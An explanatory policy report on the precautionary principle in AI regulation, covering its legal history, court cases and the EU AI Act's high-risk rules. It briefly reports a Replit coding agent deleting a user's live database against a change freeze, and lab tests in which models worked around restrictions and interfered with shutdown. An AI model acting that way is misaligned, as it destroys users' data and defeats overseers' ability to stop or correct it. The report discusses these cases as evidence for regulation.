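# The precautionary principle in AI regulation: acting on foreseeable risks before the evidence is complete

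## What is the precautionary principle, and which AI risks are foreseeable but uncertain?

The precautionary principle holds that a lack of full scientific certainty about a serious threat does not by itself justify postponing measures against it. It developed in environmental law and later spread to food, public health and consumer safety. Lawmakers and scholars now debate applying it to artificial intelligence (AI), because developers are building systems whose worst effects people can describe in some detail but cannot yet measure.

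German scientists and policymakers developed the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, the principle of foresight or precaution, in the 1970s, when forests were dying and nobody had established how far air pollution was to blame. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001), a history of fourteen hazards, traces the principle to the German Clean Air Act of 1974. The OECD's *Understanding and Applying the Precautionary Principle in the Energy Transition* dates that act to 1970 and also cites a Swedish law of 1969 that let authorities restrict an activity without showing that it would cause harm, as long as the risk was not too remote. Besides a rule about proof, the German principle included research and monitoring to catch hazards early, and a proportionality test, under which the cost of preventing a hazard should not be out of proportion to the likely benefit.

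### Rio and Wingspread

There is no single agreed wording. The OECD cites academic work that counted at least 19 definitions. Most discussions start from two of them.

The older formulation is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It commits states to a precautionary approach "according to their capabilities". Where there are threats of "serious or irreversible damage", they may not use "lack of full scientific certainty" as a reason for postponing "cost-effective measures" against environmental degradation. These phrases limit the rule. A small, easily repaired harm does not qualify, and a government can still reject a measure that costs a great deal and protects very little. The rule also removes only one excuse for delay and requires no particular action, so a state may still wait for other reasons.

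The other text came from a weekend meeting that the Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), an American organisation, held in January 1998 at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The 32 participants were scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists. They complained that risk assessment and cost-benefit analysis favour new products when their safety is uncertain, and then leave victims to prove what harmed them. Their statement, printed in full in SEHN's *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998), calls for precautionary measures against threats to health or the environment "even if some cause and effect relationships are not fully established scientifically". It places the burden of proof on whoever wants to carry out the activity, not on the public. It also calls for an open process that includes the people affected and considers all the alternatives,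 including doing nothing.

The American law professor Cass Sunstein (2003) compared the two in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*. Wingspread drops the requirement that the damage be serious or irreversible, which he considers a mild step, and it also drops the words "cost-effective". Reversing the burden of proof goes much further. When the evidence is inconclusive, a product stays on the market if the regulator has to prove harm, but stays off if the developer has to prove safety. Sunstein adds that everything then depends on exactly what the developer has to show. No AI company could prove that a chatbot will never hurt anyone, but it could prove that it ran a given set of tests and fixed what failed.

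Writers call the Rio type weak precaution because it permits action under uncertainty, and the Wingspread type strong precaution because it requires action or makes the proponent show that an activity is safe. Sunstein regards the weak form as a truism, useful mainly against people who demand certainty before they will spend anything, and rejects the strong form as paralysing. *Rescuing the Strong Precautionary Principle from Its Critics* (Sachs, 2011) defends the strong form, partly because it makes clear that firms must research the risks of what they sell. The two labels mark the ends of a scale. The OECD, following the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener, considers a rule more precautionary the earlier it takes effect and the more tightly it restricts the suspected source of harm.

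### Stewart's four versions

Richard Stewart (2002), in *Environmental regulatory decision making under uncertainty*, divided the precautionary principle more finely, into four versions. The AI rules in the table are invented examples of each version.

| Version | What it holds | An AI rule of this type |
|---|---|---|
| Non-preclusion | Scientific uncertainty does not rule out regulating an activity that may cause substantial harm | Developers must report serious incidents, even though nobody yet knows how common they are |
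| Margin of safety | Regulators keep an activity below the level at which anyone has found or predicted harm | Developers must add safeguards well before a model reaches the test score at which it gives real help with making a pathogen |
| Best available technology | The operator must use the best available protection unless it shows that there is no appreciable risk | Developers must guard a powerful model with the best available security, unless they show that its theft would be harmless |
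| Prohibition | The activity may not go ahead unless its proponent shows that there is no appreciable risk | No one may release an agent that can copy itself to other computers without first showing that it is safe |

The non-preclusion version is weak and adds little to Principle 15. The best-available-technology and prohibition versions are strong, and both put the burden of proof on whoever wants to go ahead. The margin-of-safety version is somewhere in between. The United States has never officially adopted the precautionary principle, but its Clean Air Act requires regulators to set air quality standards with "an adequate margin of safety".

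Stewart drew up the list as a critic of the principle. In his view, uncertainty by itself does not justify precaution, and rules that impose technology controls or bans because of it reduce social welfare. He does accept that regulators should consider people's aversion to large harms and the value of learning more before a risky activity begins.

This list of versions is also incomplete. Sunstein points out that each version combines two choices, how much uncertainty triggers a response and which tool the regulator uses, and that every regulatory tool could have its own precautionary principle. One of his additions is a disclosure version, which requires those who expose others to a possible danger to tell them about it. He gives this reading to California's Proposition 65, which makes businesses disclose exposure to carcinogens. The AI equivalent would be a duty to publish a model's safety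 tests before release. Calling an AI rule "precautionary" therefore gives very little idea of how burdensome it is, since the term can cover both a reporting form and a ban.

### Risk, uncertainty and ignorance

"Uncertain" has a narrower meaning in this field than in ordinary speech. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* gives the usual definitions. Under risk, a decision-maker knows the possible outcomes and can assign them probabilities. Under uncertainty, the decision-maker knows the outcomes, but the probabilities are missing or too vague to use. Under ignorance, even the list of outcomes is incomplete.

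The European Environment Agency illustrated risk, uncertainty and ignorance with dated examples. Asbestos dust has been a risk since 1965, because doctors know which diseases it causes and how likely they are. Antibiotics in animal feed have been an uncertainty since 1969, because resistance could pass to people but nobody could say how often. Chlorofluorocarbons, the gases that damaged the ozone layer, were an example of ignorance before 1974, because no one had foreseen that damage.

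One AI product can involve all three. A bank that uses a model to approve loans can count the defaults. The bank might also let an AI agent, which carries out multi-step tasks on its own, move customers' money. Its managers could describe what might go wrong, but they would have no record from which to estimate the odds. Wide use of either system may also have effects that nobody has thought of.

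The European Environment Agency argues that regulators could have prepared better for harms no one had thought of. Chlorofluorocarbons and similar chemicals were artificial, lasted for a very long time and spread everywhere. Anyone who knew this could have worked out at the start that any problem they caused would take many years to go away. AI model weights, the numbers that make up a trained system, are roughly similar in that once a developer publishes them, anyone can copy them and no one can recall them. A regulator can therefore judge how hard it would be to repair a harm without knowing which harm will occur.

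### What "foreseeable" means

A harm can be foreseeable even when no one can assign it a probability. The term comes from negligence law, under which people pay for damage they cause by carelessness. The *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American law excerpted in Open Casebook's *Breach of Duty*, lists three main factors in judging whether someone took reasonable care: the foreseeable likelihood of harm, its foreseeable severity, and the burden of the precautions that would reduce it. The standard is what a reasonable person would anticipate, and a rough sense of likelihood is enough. For example, a builder who leaves a trench open beside a school can foresee that a child may fall in without consulting accident statistics. The burden of precautions plays much the same role here as "cost-effective" does in Principle 15.

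*Foreseeability Conventions* recounts that critics have objected for more than a century that a court can make almost any consequence look foreseeable or unforeseeable, depending largely on how broadly it is described. In July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a user's live database during a freeze on changes. Anyone could have foreseen that an agent with the power to delete data might delete the wrong data, but probably nobody could have foreseen that this agent would wipe this database against these instructions. In a lawsuit, the injured party will argue for the broad description and the developer for the narrow one. The developer has a point, since the inner workings of AI systems make particular errors close to impossible to predict.

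Foreseeing harm is easier for legislators when they write an ex ante duty, one that applies before any harm occurs, because they need to foresee only the type of harm. They can then require, for example, that an agent ask a person before it deletes anything. But if they define the type as broadly as "AI may hurt people", every risk is foreseeable, so calling a risk foreseeable doesn't distinguish it from any other.

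In this report, a foreseeable but uncertain risk is a harm with a credible mechanism that informed people can describe in advance, but whose probability or size the evidence does not yet settle. Requiring a mechanism keeps the idea usable. The philosopher David Resnik, whose account the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises, suggests judging credibility by asking whether the suspected threat fits with what is already known, whether it has precedents or close analogies, and how precisely anyone can state it. He also distinguishes plausible threats from probable ones, since a threat can be plausible even if most people think it will never happen.

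### Sorting AI harms

With that test, AI harms fall into three groups: those for which there is already evidence, those that are foreseeable but uncertain, and conjecture.

Biased hiring is the standard example of an AI harm that has already occurred. Amazon trained an experimental recruiting tool on ten years of résumés, most of them from men, and found in 2015 that it marked down résumés containing the word "women's". The company dropped the project. Fraud using faked voices and faces is another example. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of colleagues. People still argue about how common such harms are and what to do about them, but a government doesn't need the precautionary principle to act on them, because ordinary prevention is enough.

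Loss of control over an autonomous agent is a foreseeable but uncertain risk. A company could give an agent a goal and access to email, code and payments. The agent could then take a step its operators did not intend, and they might notice too late or be unable to stop it. The Replit incident is a small-scale precedent, and in laboratory tests researchers have watched models work around restrictions and interfere with attempts to shut them down. But nobody knows how often an agent would cause widespread damage before anyone could intervene, or has a good estimate of how bad that damage would be.

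A risk counts as foreseeable but uncertain if informed people can describe and test a route to it, and researchers are already testing parts of the route to the large-scale version of this risk. Sceptics would call that version conjecture, arguing that a deleted database is a long way from a disaster and that each step between the two is a guess. Their objection is strong against confident forecasts of catastrophe, but it seems weaker against classing the risk as foreseeable but uncertain.

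A warning is conjecture when there is no such route to harm. Suppose someone warns that an email spam filter will form a plan against its users. The filter only sorts messages and has no lasting goals, so a regulator has nothing to examine. The same is true of the claim that AI will "somehow" bring down civilisation. The OECD excludes hypothetical effects and imaginary risks from the principle, and EU courts do not accept them as grounds for a precautionary measure.

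This classification applies to a particular claim at a particular date, and a harm's category can change as evidence accumulates. Bias in hiring software was foreseeable as soon as firms began training it on their own past decisions, because it would copy them. Amazon later examined its own tool and found such bias. A change of category can take only a few years. The European Environment Agency classes mesothelioma, a cancer caused by asbestos dust, as a matter of ignorance before 1959 and as a known risk from 1965.

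Thorough research can also show that a concern was unfounded. The European Environment Agency writes that continuing the restriction in that case is "in no way precautionary". But more research does not always reduce uncertainty. When Canadian scientists added more biological data to a model of how fish species interact, the results suggested that the interactions were less predictable than they had seemed.

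A harm may also stay uncertain because nobody looks for it. British scientists identified BSE, or mad cow disease, in 1986, but research into whether cows passed it to their calves began only in 1989. It eventually showed that they did. Meanwhile, the European Environment Agency notes, the government kept citing the absence of evidence as reassurance. The companies that build AI models hold much of the relevant evidence about their risks, so how long a risk stays uncertain depends partly on what those companies choose to test and publish.

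### The Collingridge dilemma

Waiting until a harm is better understood can make it harder to prevent. In 1980 David Collingridge, of the Technology Policy Unit at the University of Aston in England, described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology*. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but cannot tell what it will do. By the time its effects are clear, firms and households have built their routines around it, and changing it has become slow and expensive. A developer can narrow an AI agent's permissions in an afternoon before release. Once thousands of companies run their payrolls through that agent, the same change disrupts payroll for all of them. People who work on AI policy call a closely related problem the evidence dilemma.

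Collingridge recommended what he called intelligent trial and error, rather than holding a technology back until someone proves it safe. This means spreading decisions among many people, choosing designs that people can alter later, moving in small steps and learning quickly while mistakes still do little damage. The advice works much better for a chatbot whose developer can withdraw a bad update the same day than for published model weights, which the developer cannot take back.

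## When does the law allow duties before the evidence is complete?

Companies that lose money under a precautionary rule often challenge it in court, and judges then have to decide how much evidence was enough. European Union (EU) and American courts have both upheld rules against unproven harms, as long as a public body had examined the science and found a real danger. Both have also refused to let regulators act on a bare possibility. International law is much less settled. The leading cases concern pig feed, diet pills, petrol and beef, so they apply to AI only by analogy.

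### The European Commission's conditions

The EU treaties mention the precautionary principle once, in their provisions on the environment, and do not define it. The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives the fullest official account of how to use it. The Commission, which proposes EU legislation, wrote it partly to stop governments from using precaution as an excuse to protect their own industries. It is guidance and does not change the treaties or any statute, but the EU courts have largely adopted its approach.

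Officials first identify a potentially dangerous effect, and scientists then assess it as fully as the data allow. They describe the hazard, estimate who is exposed to it, and combine the two to judge the overall risk. For an AI agent that makes payments, they would need to establish what it could do wrong, how much damage each error could do, and how many businesses run it with each set of permissions. The Commission does not expect scientists to complete every step successfully. If there are reasonable grounds for concern but too little data to determine the risk, decision-makers may use the precautionary principle. They should consider a minority scientific view if the scientists who hold it are credible.

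Any measure must be proportional to the level of protection the authorities have chosen and must not aim at zero risk. The Commission wants officials to consider milder options, such as tighter controls or provisional limits, but accepts that a total ban is sometimes the only response. Measures must not discriminate, so an AI rule could not burden American models and spare equally capable French ones. They must also be consistent with measures in similar fields where the science is complete. If regulators approve infusion pumps for hospitals after a known set of tests, they would need a reason to demand far more of AI software that sets the same doses. Officials must compare the costs and benefits of acting and of not acting, although they may give public health more weight than money.

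After a measure takes effect, the authorities must review it as the science develops. They may keep it for as long as the data remain inconclusive and the risk seems too high. They should also be able to make someone responsible for producing the missing evidence. Medicines law does this by requiring companies to demonstrate safety before they sell a medicine. Where no approval system exists, the Commission lets authorities put the burden of proof on a producer in a specific case, but adds that this "cannot be made a general rule". It thus rejects the general reversal of the burden that the Wingspread participants had called for two years earlier.

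Proportionality is the loosest of these conditions. The Commission compares a measure with the chosen level of protection, and it calls judging what risk is acceptable "an eminently political responsibility". A government that tolerates almost no risk from AI agents can therefore justify much heavier duties on the same evidence than one that tolerates some.

### Pfizer and the antibiotic in animal feed

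In September 2002, the EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) reviewed a precautionary ban in detail. For years, farmers had mixed low doses of antibiotics into feed because the animals grew faster and ate less. One of these drugs, virginiamycin, belongs to the streptogramins, a class that doctors also use to treat people. Scientists feared that resistance to the drug would pass from animals to people, and Denmark banned it from feed. Denmark's veterinary laboratory admitted there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins, but warned that this could change.

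Expert advice was split. The World Health Organization and other bodies recommended in 1997 and 1998 that farmers stop using such antibiotics, at once or gradually. In July 1998 the EU's own Scientific Committee for Animal Nutrition found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, and said that a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passed from livestock. A week later Denmark submitted new evidence of transfer from a study on live rats, but the committee replied that the study added nothing new. In December the Council, made up of ministers from the member states, still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics, and called the ban an interim measure that it could reconsider.

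In *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the Council's ban on virginiamycin. Pfizer, the world's only producer, had sued with the support of Spanish associations of pig and cattle farmers. It argued that the Council had pursued an unrealistic "zero risk" and had put politics before science.

The lawyer Olivier Segnana shows in *The Precautionary Principle* (2002) that the judges were stricter about procedure than about the final decision. Authorities must obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as possible from independent experts who work openly. They may depart from an expert committee's opinion only for reasons "of a scientific level at least commensurate" with it. The Council met this test by drawing on parts of the committee's analysis and on three studies. The judges were less happy that nobody had properly consulted the committee about the rat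 study, but they excused the omission as exceptional because the institutions already knew enough to interpret the study.

The judges asked only whether the Council had made a manifest error in its decision, and they found none. Antibiotic resistance had appeared around the world and was "a virtually irreversible phenomenon", and doctors benefit from having several antibiotics in reserve. The Council did not have to wait for more research, or for patients to fall ill, because waiting would defeat the purpose of precaution. It was also not bound by the committee's view, because "scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority", the court wrote.

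The court nevertheless ruled that a preventive measure cannot rest on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". According to the court's press release, which appears in Times Higher Education's *Applying precautionary principle to veterinary pharmaceuticals, CFI upholds ban on antibiotic additives* (2002), risk implies some probability that the harm will occur. No one can prove that a product carries no risk, so if a bare possibility were enough, an authority could ban anything, and requiring scientific evidence would not help a court tell caution from an arbitrary decision.

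A laboratory test in which an AI model works around its restrictions is roughly comparable to the rat study. It shows that a mechanism can operate in artificial conditions, but not how often this would happen outside the laboratory. An EU duty to test and monitor powerful agents, based on results like these and credible expert warnings, would probably pass the *Pfizer* test, but a ban based only on speculation about a future system's goals probably would not. Developers could object, with some force, that scientists had already found resistant bacteria in many countries, while there is no similar record of agents escaping control on a large scale.

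In a companion case decided the same day, *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics, bacitracin zinc. No one had asked the committee about that drug, but the court let the institutions rely on what scientists knew about related antibiotics. A regulator might similarly use tests of one AI model as evidence about others with a similar design. That inference would be weaker, since two models with nearly the same design can behave differently after different training.

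### Artegodan and the reach of the principle

Both antibiotic cases concerned human health, although the treaty mentions precaution only for the environment. Two months later, the Court of First Instance gave the fullest justification for this wider use in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002), a case about amphetamine-like diet pills. In 1996 the EU's medicines committee had linked such drugs to primary pulmonary hypertension, a usually fatal lung disease, but judged that an average weight loss of 2 to 5 kilograms justified keeping them on sale with revised product information. In 1999 it changed its mind on the same data, because doctors had come to agree that an obesity drug should work in the long term. The Commission then ordered member states to withdraw the pills.

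The judges noted that the treaty also demands a high level of protection for health and consumers, and makes health and environmental protection part of every EU policy. From these provisions they derived a general principle of EU law that requires authorities to take appropriate measures against "specific potential risks to public health, safety and the environment" and to put these interests before economic ones. That wording fairly easily covers an AI system that could injure people. It is harder to apply to biased hiring and manipulated elections, and a legislator would do better to base rules about them on equality law or fundamental rights.

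The Commission still lost the case. The court held that the Commission had no power to order the withdrawals, and that they would have been unlawful even if it had. A company must prove that a medicine is safe and effective before selling it, but once the medicine is approved, the burden of proof passes to the authority. The authority then needs "solid and convincing evidence" that reasonably raises doubts about the medicine, though it does not have to settle the scientific dispute. A new consensus among doctors, without new data, was not enough. By analogy, an open letter from worried researchers would do little by itself to justify withdrawing an approved AI product, but a new test result could help a great deal.

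The Commission appealed. In 2003 the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, confirmed that the Commission had lacked the power to act and did not rule on the other issues. The passage on the general principle was therefore not necessary to the outcome, though EU courts have repeated it in later judgments.

### Leaded petrol and benzene in the United States

American law has no general precautionary principle. An agency has only the powers Congress gives it, so the wording of the statute determines how early it may act.

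The main precedent for early action is *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), decided by the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. The Clean Air Act let the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restrict fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health". About 90% of American petrol contained lead, and cars produced about 90% of the lead in the air. But people also took in lead from food, and children from old paint. Nobody could tell where the lead in a person's blood had come from, so nobody could measure the harm from petrol alone. The EPA concluded that the emissions presented "a significant risk of harm", especially to city children, and ordered refiners to cut lead in stages, to an average of half a gram per gallon after five years.

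Manufacturers argued that the EPA needed proof of actual harm, or at least a finding that harm was probable. The court disagreed by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that a hurricane can endanger a town and then miss it, so danger does not require injury. It does not require a fixed probability either, because the public can be in danger from "a lesser risk of a greater harm" or from a greater risk of a lesser one. The majority called the risk needed to justify regulation "inversely proportional" to the harm, which, taken literally, means that a harm ten times as bad needs only a tenth of the probability.

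That formula appeals to people who worry about AI catastrophes because it would let a very small probability of enormous harm justify action. The judges did not have to apply it to such a small probability, since they had a finding of significant risk and the EPA had chosen a gradual reduction over an immediate ban. They drew the formula from a 1975 case about asbestos-like waste in Lake Superior. In that case, another appeals court relied on "an acceptable but unproved medical theory" that the waste caused cancer, but still gave the company a reasonable time to stop discharging it.

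In 1977 Congress confirmed the majority's approach by rewriting the relevant parts of the Clean Air Act to cover pollution that may "reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health. The judges had also given "great deference" to the EPA's reading of the statute. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, however, courts have to decide for themselves what an unclear statute means, so an agency that stretched an old law to cover AI could expect much less deference.

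In 1980 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down a rule on benzene, an industrial chemical that causes leukaemia at high exposures. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) had cut the limit in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. Its policy was to presume that no level of a carcinogen is safe unless someone clearly proves otherwise, and to set the lowest limit that industry could achieve. The policy did not require evidence of leukaemia at 10 parts per million, and OSHA's evidence of harm at that level was "sketchy at best". OSHA estimated that the rule would require about $266 million in capital spending and lower the exposure of 35,000 workers. In one part of the oil industry, the first-year cost was $82,000 for each worker protected.

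Justice John Paul Stevens, writing for four of the nine justices, held that OSHA first had to find a significant risk at the existing limit. A fifth justice voted against the rule on the separate ground that Congress had given OSHA too much power. Stevens required OSHA to show that a significant risk was more likely than not, but he did not demand certainty. He allowed agencies to use cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists supported them.

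The two decisions are closer than they look, because in *Ethyl* the EPA had found a significant risk, the step OSHA skipped. The Stevens opinion requires an agency to show that a risk is probably significant, not that harm will probably happen, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of death can be significant. This requirement could still be a serious obstacle to regulating AI agents. An agency would need some estimate of how often these systems cause serious damage, and that estimate is missing for foreseeable but uncertain risks.

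Legislators need much less evidence than agencies do. When Congress or a state writes an ordinary economic duty into a statute, courts uphold it if there is any conceivable rational reason for it. In *FCC v. Beach Communications* (1993), the Supreme Court held that such a law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data." Courts look harder at laws that restrict or compel speech, and AI companies can argue that some disclosure duties fall into that category. But a state legislature could require tests of AI agents on weaker evidence than a federal agency would need to require them under a general safety statute. EU courts review legislation more strictly. The ban in *Pfizer* was legislation, and it still had to satisfy proportionality.

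### When a government must act

In all these cases a government had wanted to act. It is harder to show that the law can force a reluctant government to act. Principle 15 of the Rio Declaration only removes an excuse for delay, and the European Commission states that doing nothing can be a proper response. In *Pfizer* the court held that authorities may act early. But the judges in *Artegodan* wrote that the principle requires appropriate measures, and in particular that an authority must suspend or withdraw a medicine when new data raise serious doubts about it and make the balance of benefits and risks unfavourable.

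The legal scholar Giulia Claudia Leonelli, in *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, presents the principle as an internal limit on the EU institutions' discretion. They have wide freedom to decide but cannot use it to ignore serious doubts. In 2007, for example, after Sweden sued, the Court of First Instance annulled the Commission's approval of the weedkiller paraquat, partly because the Commission had not properly examined research on a possible link with Parkinson's disease. The limit applies to legislation too, at least in theory. In *Blaise* (2019), which *Fact or Fiction* examines, activists on trial in France for damaging containers of weedkiller argued that the EU's pesticide regulation itself violated the principle. The Court of Justice tested the regulation against the principle, looking for a manifest error, and found none.

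A duty to act is therefore strongest where companies already need approval, because a court can annul an authority's decision to approve a doubtful product. Where no licensing law exists, someone who thinks governments should license AI models has no such decision to challenge. American courts can also order an agency to decide without telling it what to decide. In 1973, after an environmental group complained of delay, the D.C. Circuit gave the EPA 30 days to reach a decision on lead.

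### Is there an international duty to regulate AI?

Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that states are already obliged to act against the most extreme AI risk, human extinction. They accept that scientists disagree on whether AI could cause it, but argue that experts generally consider the risk greater than zero. They cite a 2022 survey of AI researchers in which over a third thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as an all-out nuclear war. They say existing laws deal with smaller problems such as privacy and consumer safety.

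They argue that precaution has become a general principle of international law, which binds states without a specific treaty, and that it now extends to any threat to humanity's existence. They add that human rights law requires states to protect life as well as refrain from taking it. They conclude that if uncertainty is no excuse for inaction and the threat is to everyone's life, states have a positive duty to regulate.

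The claim about the principle's status is the weakest step. The European Commission made a similar claim in 2000, when it called precaution "a full-fledged and general principle of international law". It had an interest in the matter because the EU had recently lost a case at the World Trade Organization (WTO). The United States and Canada had challenged the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, and the EU argued that precaution was already binding customary law. In its 1998 *Hormones* ruling, the WTO's Appellate Body found the principle's status outside environmental law unclear and declined to decide it. It added that the WTO's agreement on food safety and animal and plant health (the SPS Agreement) requires measures to be based on a risk assessment, and that precaution could not override this duty. The EU had general studies of the hormones and cancer, but too little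 evidence on residues in meat.

The Appellate Body did help cautious governments in other ways, holding that a risk assessment need not produce numbers and that a government may rely on qualified scientists who hold a minority view. But it ruled that a government may not rely merely on the uncertainty that always remains because science can never prove complete safety. The EU court later set a similar limit in *Pfizer*.

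The SPS Agreement has its own precautionary clause, Article 5.7. When scientific evidence is insufficient, a state may adopt a provisional measure based on the information it has. It must then look for the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time. The European Commission interprets "provisional" to mean until the science improves, however long that takes, but it does not accept tight budgets or political priorities as reasons for excessive delay. The clause covers food and animal and plant health, so it would not govern AI, but an AI law could easily copy its design.

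In the *Biotech* case of 2006, a WTO panel read the clause narrowly. Several EU countries had banned genetically modified crops that the EU's own scientific committees had assessed and found acceptable. The panel held that because those assessments existed, the evidence was not "insufficient" and Article 5.7 did not apply. In *Pfizer*, by contrast, the EU court had let politicians act despite a sceptical committee. The *Biotech* panel also declined to say whether precaution was a general principle of international law, noting that the legal debate was continuing.

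Neither WTO ruling refutes Druzin and colleagues, since both left the question open. Two later opinions help their case, but both concerned the environment. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw a trend towards making precaution part of customary law, and in 2025 the International Court of Justice treated it as a guide to states' duties on climate change. The Dutch lawyer Arie Trouwborst has long argued that precaution already binds all states as custom, but only for environmental harm. If he is right, the principle would not cover AI even if it were firmly established. *Artegodan* does not extend the international rule to AI, because the judges derived their wider principle from the EU's own treaties, which do not bind states outside it.

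The argument from the right to life may be stronger without the precautionary principle. The UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote in 2018 that states' duty to protect life extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats". That wording does not require proof or mention the environment. The committee's interpretations carry weight but do not bind states, and China, home to some of the leading AI developers, has signed the treaty but never ratified it. A duty to protect life also usually leaves governments to choose the means, so a state could claim to meet it with safety tests and incident reports, without ever considering a halt to development. The claim that states already have a duty to regulate AI against extinction therefore seems overstated, though there is a reasonable case that they are not permitted to ignore the risk altogether.

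### AI laws that name the principle

An AI law could settle part of this dispute by explicitly adopting the precautionary principle, but few do. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, adopted the first binding international treaty on AI in May 2024. Its articles don't mention the principle, but they require states to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, with attention to "actual and potential impacts" on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. Druzin and colleagues object that the treaty does not specifically address extinction. The EU AI Act does not name the principle either, although a recital in the code of practice for general-purpose models does. In 2017 the European Parliament included the principle in a proposed code of conduct for robotics engineers, but the code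 had no legal force.

Brazil's Bill 2338, which the president of the Senate introduced in 2023, lists precaution among its principles for developing and using AI. It also cites the precautionary principle in its rules on impact assessments, the reports in which companies examine a system's likely effects. If a system could do irreversible damage, the people who assess it would also have to consider evidence that is "incipient, incomplete or speculative". The Senate passed a revised version in December 2024 and sent it to the lower house.

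An EU court would not accept speculation as the basis for a ban, but the Brazilian clause, as introduced, only requires a company to consider speculative evidence when it writes its assessment. A duty to look into a doubtful risk is far less burdensome than a prohibition, and it can produce the evidence a regulator would need before going further.

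## How does the EU AI Act impose duties on systems that have not yet caused harm?

The EU AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk according to their purpose, so its rules for those systems cover products that have never harmed anyone. A company that sells software for a listed use, such as ranking job applicants or pricing health insurance, must look for foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the product before the first sale. Regulators do not have to show that the product has hurt anyone. These duties are not yet in force because the EU postponed them in July 2026, until December 2027 for most of the systems discussed here. The official reasons for the delay had little to do with evidence about risk.

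### Classification by use

The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity (amended text reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition is hard to apply to foreseeable but uncertain risks, since nobody knows their probability. But nobody has to calculate the risk of a particular system to find out whether it is high-risk, because legislators made that judgment in advance for whole categories of systems.

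A system can be classed as high-risk in two ways. Article 6(1) covers systems that are products already regulated by EU safety law, or safety components of such products, if the product needs an outside body's assessment before sale. Article 6(2) covers systems with a use listed in Annex III, which is printed in full in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*. The annex covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. Only certain uses within each area count. For example, the list includes scoring people's creditworthiness but not detecting financial fraud.

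The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) call a system's intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" of whether it falls under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses. The intended purpose is the use that the provider (the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents. A system can fall under Annex III before anyone uses it. Adding a human reviewer does not take it off the list, because the reviewer does not change what the system is for. According to the law firm SRD Rechtsanwälte's *High-Risk AI under the EU AI Act*, the draft would even treat a general-purpose chatbot as high-risk if its provider's documents do not consistently rule out the listed uses.

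This method needs no accident statistics, and a company can usually tell early in development whether the rules will apply. It is also crude, because two hiring tools go into the same category even if one has ten times the error rate of the other.

### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Article 6(3) releases some of the listed systems. A system in Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, for instance because it does not materially influence a decision. A provider might take this as an invitation to submit evidence of safety. But the Act ties the exemption to four conditions, and the system must be intended to do at least one of these things:

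- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents by type;
- improve the result of work that a person has already completed;
- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
- prepare for an assessment that someone else will make.

Under the European Commission's draft interpretation, deciding whether a system is exempt from high-risk classification does not involve a separate assessment of how risky it is. A provider cannot use five years of excellent test results to qualify for the exemption, but a system that meets one of the conditions may be exempt even though some risk remains. The draft is not binding, and the Court of Justice could still decide that the words "significant risk of harm" set a separate test.

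A system can never use the exemption if it profiles people, which means automatically evaluating personal aspects such as their reliability or performance at work. The provider of an exempt system must still write down its assessment of why the exemption applies before the sale, register the system in an EU database and give the assessment to any national authority that asks for it.

### What evidence the Commission needs to add a use

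The Commission can add uses to Annex III through a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation that the European Parliament or the Council can block. Article 7 requires that the new use belong to one of the eight existing areas and that its risk be at least equal to that of the uses already listed. The Commission therefore has to compare risks, not prove an absolute level of danger.

To make the comparison, the Commission must consider several criteria, including whether the use has already caused harm or has "given rise to significant concerns" about the likelihood of harm. Reports or documented allegations to national authorities can demonstrate either. The Commission can therefore act on documented concerns before anyone has been hurt.

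Concern alone probably would not be enough for the Commission to add a use to the Act's high-risk list, because it is only one of eleven criteria. Suppose teachers in several countries report that AI chatbots for careers advice steer girls away from engineering, but nobody has shown that any girl changed her plans. The reports would count, but the Commission would also have to consider how many pupils use the chatbots, how far they depend on the advice, how severe the effect might be, whether anyone could reverse it and what benefits the chatbots bring. In the version of the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7*, it must also consider whether existing EU law offers effective redress, other than claims for damages, and whether that law already prevents the risk. The Commission could compare the chatbots with a use already on the list, such as software that assesses what level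 of education a pupil may enter. If it relied only on speculation, the chatbot companies would have a good argument in court under the *Pfizer* rule against hypothetical risks.

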